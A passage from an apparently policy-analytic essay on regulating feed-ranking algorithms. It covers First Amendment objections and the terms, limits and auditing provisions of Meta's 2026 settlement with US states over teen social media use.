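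R Street's larger objection is constitutional. The First Amendment protects editorial judgement, which R Street thinks includes ranking a feed. In a 2024 case about Texas and Florida content moderation laws, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that platforms "are making expressive choices" when they apply their standards to decide what a feed displays and in what order. If so, a law that sets how much weight a comment has in ranking a feed resembles a law that tells a newspaper what to put on its front page.

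That reading is broader than the ruling. The Court vacated the appeals courts' rulings and sent the cases back, so it did not finally decide whether either law was valid. In a footnote, Kagan also set aside the question of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online, with no regard to independent content standards. A pure engagement formula looks a lot like that. A company that adds penalties for clickbait or insults may therefore have a better claim to protection than one that only maximises time spent.

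In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's feed law stand for the time being, but blocked a provision that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The First Amendment objection is much weaker outside social media, because a hospital's risk score or a landlord's pricing software expresses little that the amendment was meant to protect.

R Street also has doubts about disclosure rules. A Massachusetts bill would require outside audits of how platforms target minors, and R Street argues that officials might use the findings to restrict speech. It is more favorable to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a federal proposal to give independent experts controlled access to platforms' data, though it wants clear rules on privacy and on who is liable if researchers leak the data. R Street would rather rely on competition and on software that lets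 users choose their own ranking. This is attractive for users who know what they want, but it does less for the great majority, who never change their settings.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's settlement of August 2026 is a test of what determined regulators can get. The states had internal documents and sworn testimony about metrics, and a jury was already hearing the case. They could also ask for terms that a legislature might not be able to impose.

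Meta will pay US states up to $17.1 billion under its settlement over teen social media use, of which $12 billion is guaranteed, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The remaining $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties and payments. If they do, Meta must also extend its night-time block and tighten its daily limit. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The judge entered a final judgment on the day the parties announced the deal (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026).

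The table combines the main terms for teenagers from Bansal and Hendrix and from EPIC, a group that campaigns for privacy.

| Term | How it applies | What it does to the ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | By default; only a parent can raise it | Limits how long the feed can operate |
| No access overnight | By default | The same |
| Notifications muted in school hours | By default | Removes one way of raising sessions |
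| Like and reaction counts hidden | By default | Leaves it alone |
| Chronological feed | Optional, though a parent can require it | Replaces it for those who switch |
| Autoplay off | Optional, though a parent can require it | Leaves it alone |

None of these terms sets a label, a weight or a success metric for the default feed. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which brings cases against technology companies, complained to Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies on parents instead of addressing "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that the deal also leaves infinite scroll in place.

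The time limit still has some effect on incentives. Suppose three teenagers use Instagram for 45 minutes, two and a half hours and four hours a day. A two-hour limit reduces their total from 435 minutes to 285, or by about a third. A team can no longer gain by keeping the two heavier users on longer. It can still gain up to 75 minutes a day from the first teenager, whose use would have to nearly triple to reach the limit. For most of the day, and for most moderate users, the team can optimize the feed for the same objective as before.

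The defaults will probably determine how much the other measures matter. When Instagram's break reminder was optional, about two teenagers in a thousand used that kind of feature. The new limit is on by default, so it should reach nearly everyone whose age Meta identifies correctly. Meta has a year to build a system that distinguishes children under 13, teenagers and adults to an agreed accuracy. The chronological feed is off by default, and few teenagers may see it without pressure from parents. It also isn't clearly better for those who do. In the 2020 election experiments, it reduced the time people spent on the platform but showed them more content from untrustworthy sources.

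The outside auditor is the most promising part. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, and EPIC says the audits will last five years. The auditor can see raw data, internal documents and messages, and can take concerns directly to the committee. That is far more than Guidehouse could do when it reviewed Meta's housing advertisements using totals that Meta supplied. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it.

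The auditor's other recommendations are not binding, and its task is to judge how Meta carries out the agreed terms. If it found that the feed gave a large weight to late-evening sessions, it would apparently have no term to enforce unless the weight undermined one of the listed protections. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, welcomed the independent check but noted that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. Some secrecy is reasonable when the files contain children's messages or details that would help people evade safety systems. There seems to be less reason to withhold totals, such as the share of teenagers who reach the limit or switch to the chronological feed. Partial publication is feasible, since the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their audit reports with confidential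 passages removed.

Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers worry the states won concessions that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order had imposed them. The term on like counts is an example, since the appeals court had blocked much the same rule in California's law. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, took the opposite view, telling Bansal and Hendrix that by asking the court to approve these protections, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design. This seems too strong, because Meta admitted no wrongdoing and a company can agree to more than a government could force on it.

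### When a regulator picks the number

The states could have asked for a limit on the objective or on its results. The numerical targets in Meta's housing settlement are a precedent, and these binding targets evidently changed what the software did. In Imana and colleagues' tests, Meta's system corrected audiences much more for housing advertisements, where the targets applied, than for job and credit advertisements, where Meta made corrections only voluntarily.

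Like any other metric, the court-approved target could also be met in an unintended way, since Meta could reach it by showing an advertisement to fewer people. Officials are no better than product managers at foreseeing such problems, and they are slower to correct them. X has changed the weight of "not interested" several times since August, while changing a court-approved target requires the parties to agree or a judge to decide.

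For feeds, the choice of number would also be political. An official who can set a limit on "divisive" posts can set it to suit the party in power, and a language model or a panel of raters would have to decide which posts count. Harm that users report themselves is a safer measure. A regulator could require a platform to ask a random sample of teenagers each month about unwanted sexual contact, publish the results, and explain any rise. The regulator would not have to judge any post, and the company could choose how to reduce the figure.

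Buyers can demand evidence about an objective without a new law. A hospital can refuse to pay for a risk score until the vendor names the label, explains who chose it, and shows how ill patients are in each band of scores. The vendor of the 2019 score ran that analysis itself after outsiders contacted it.
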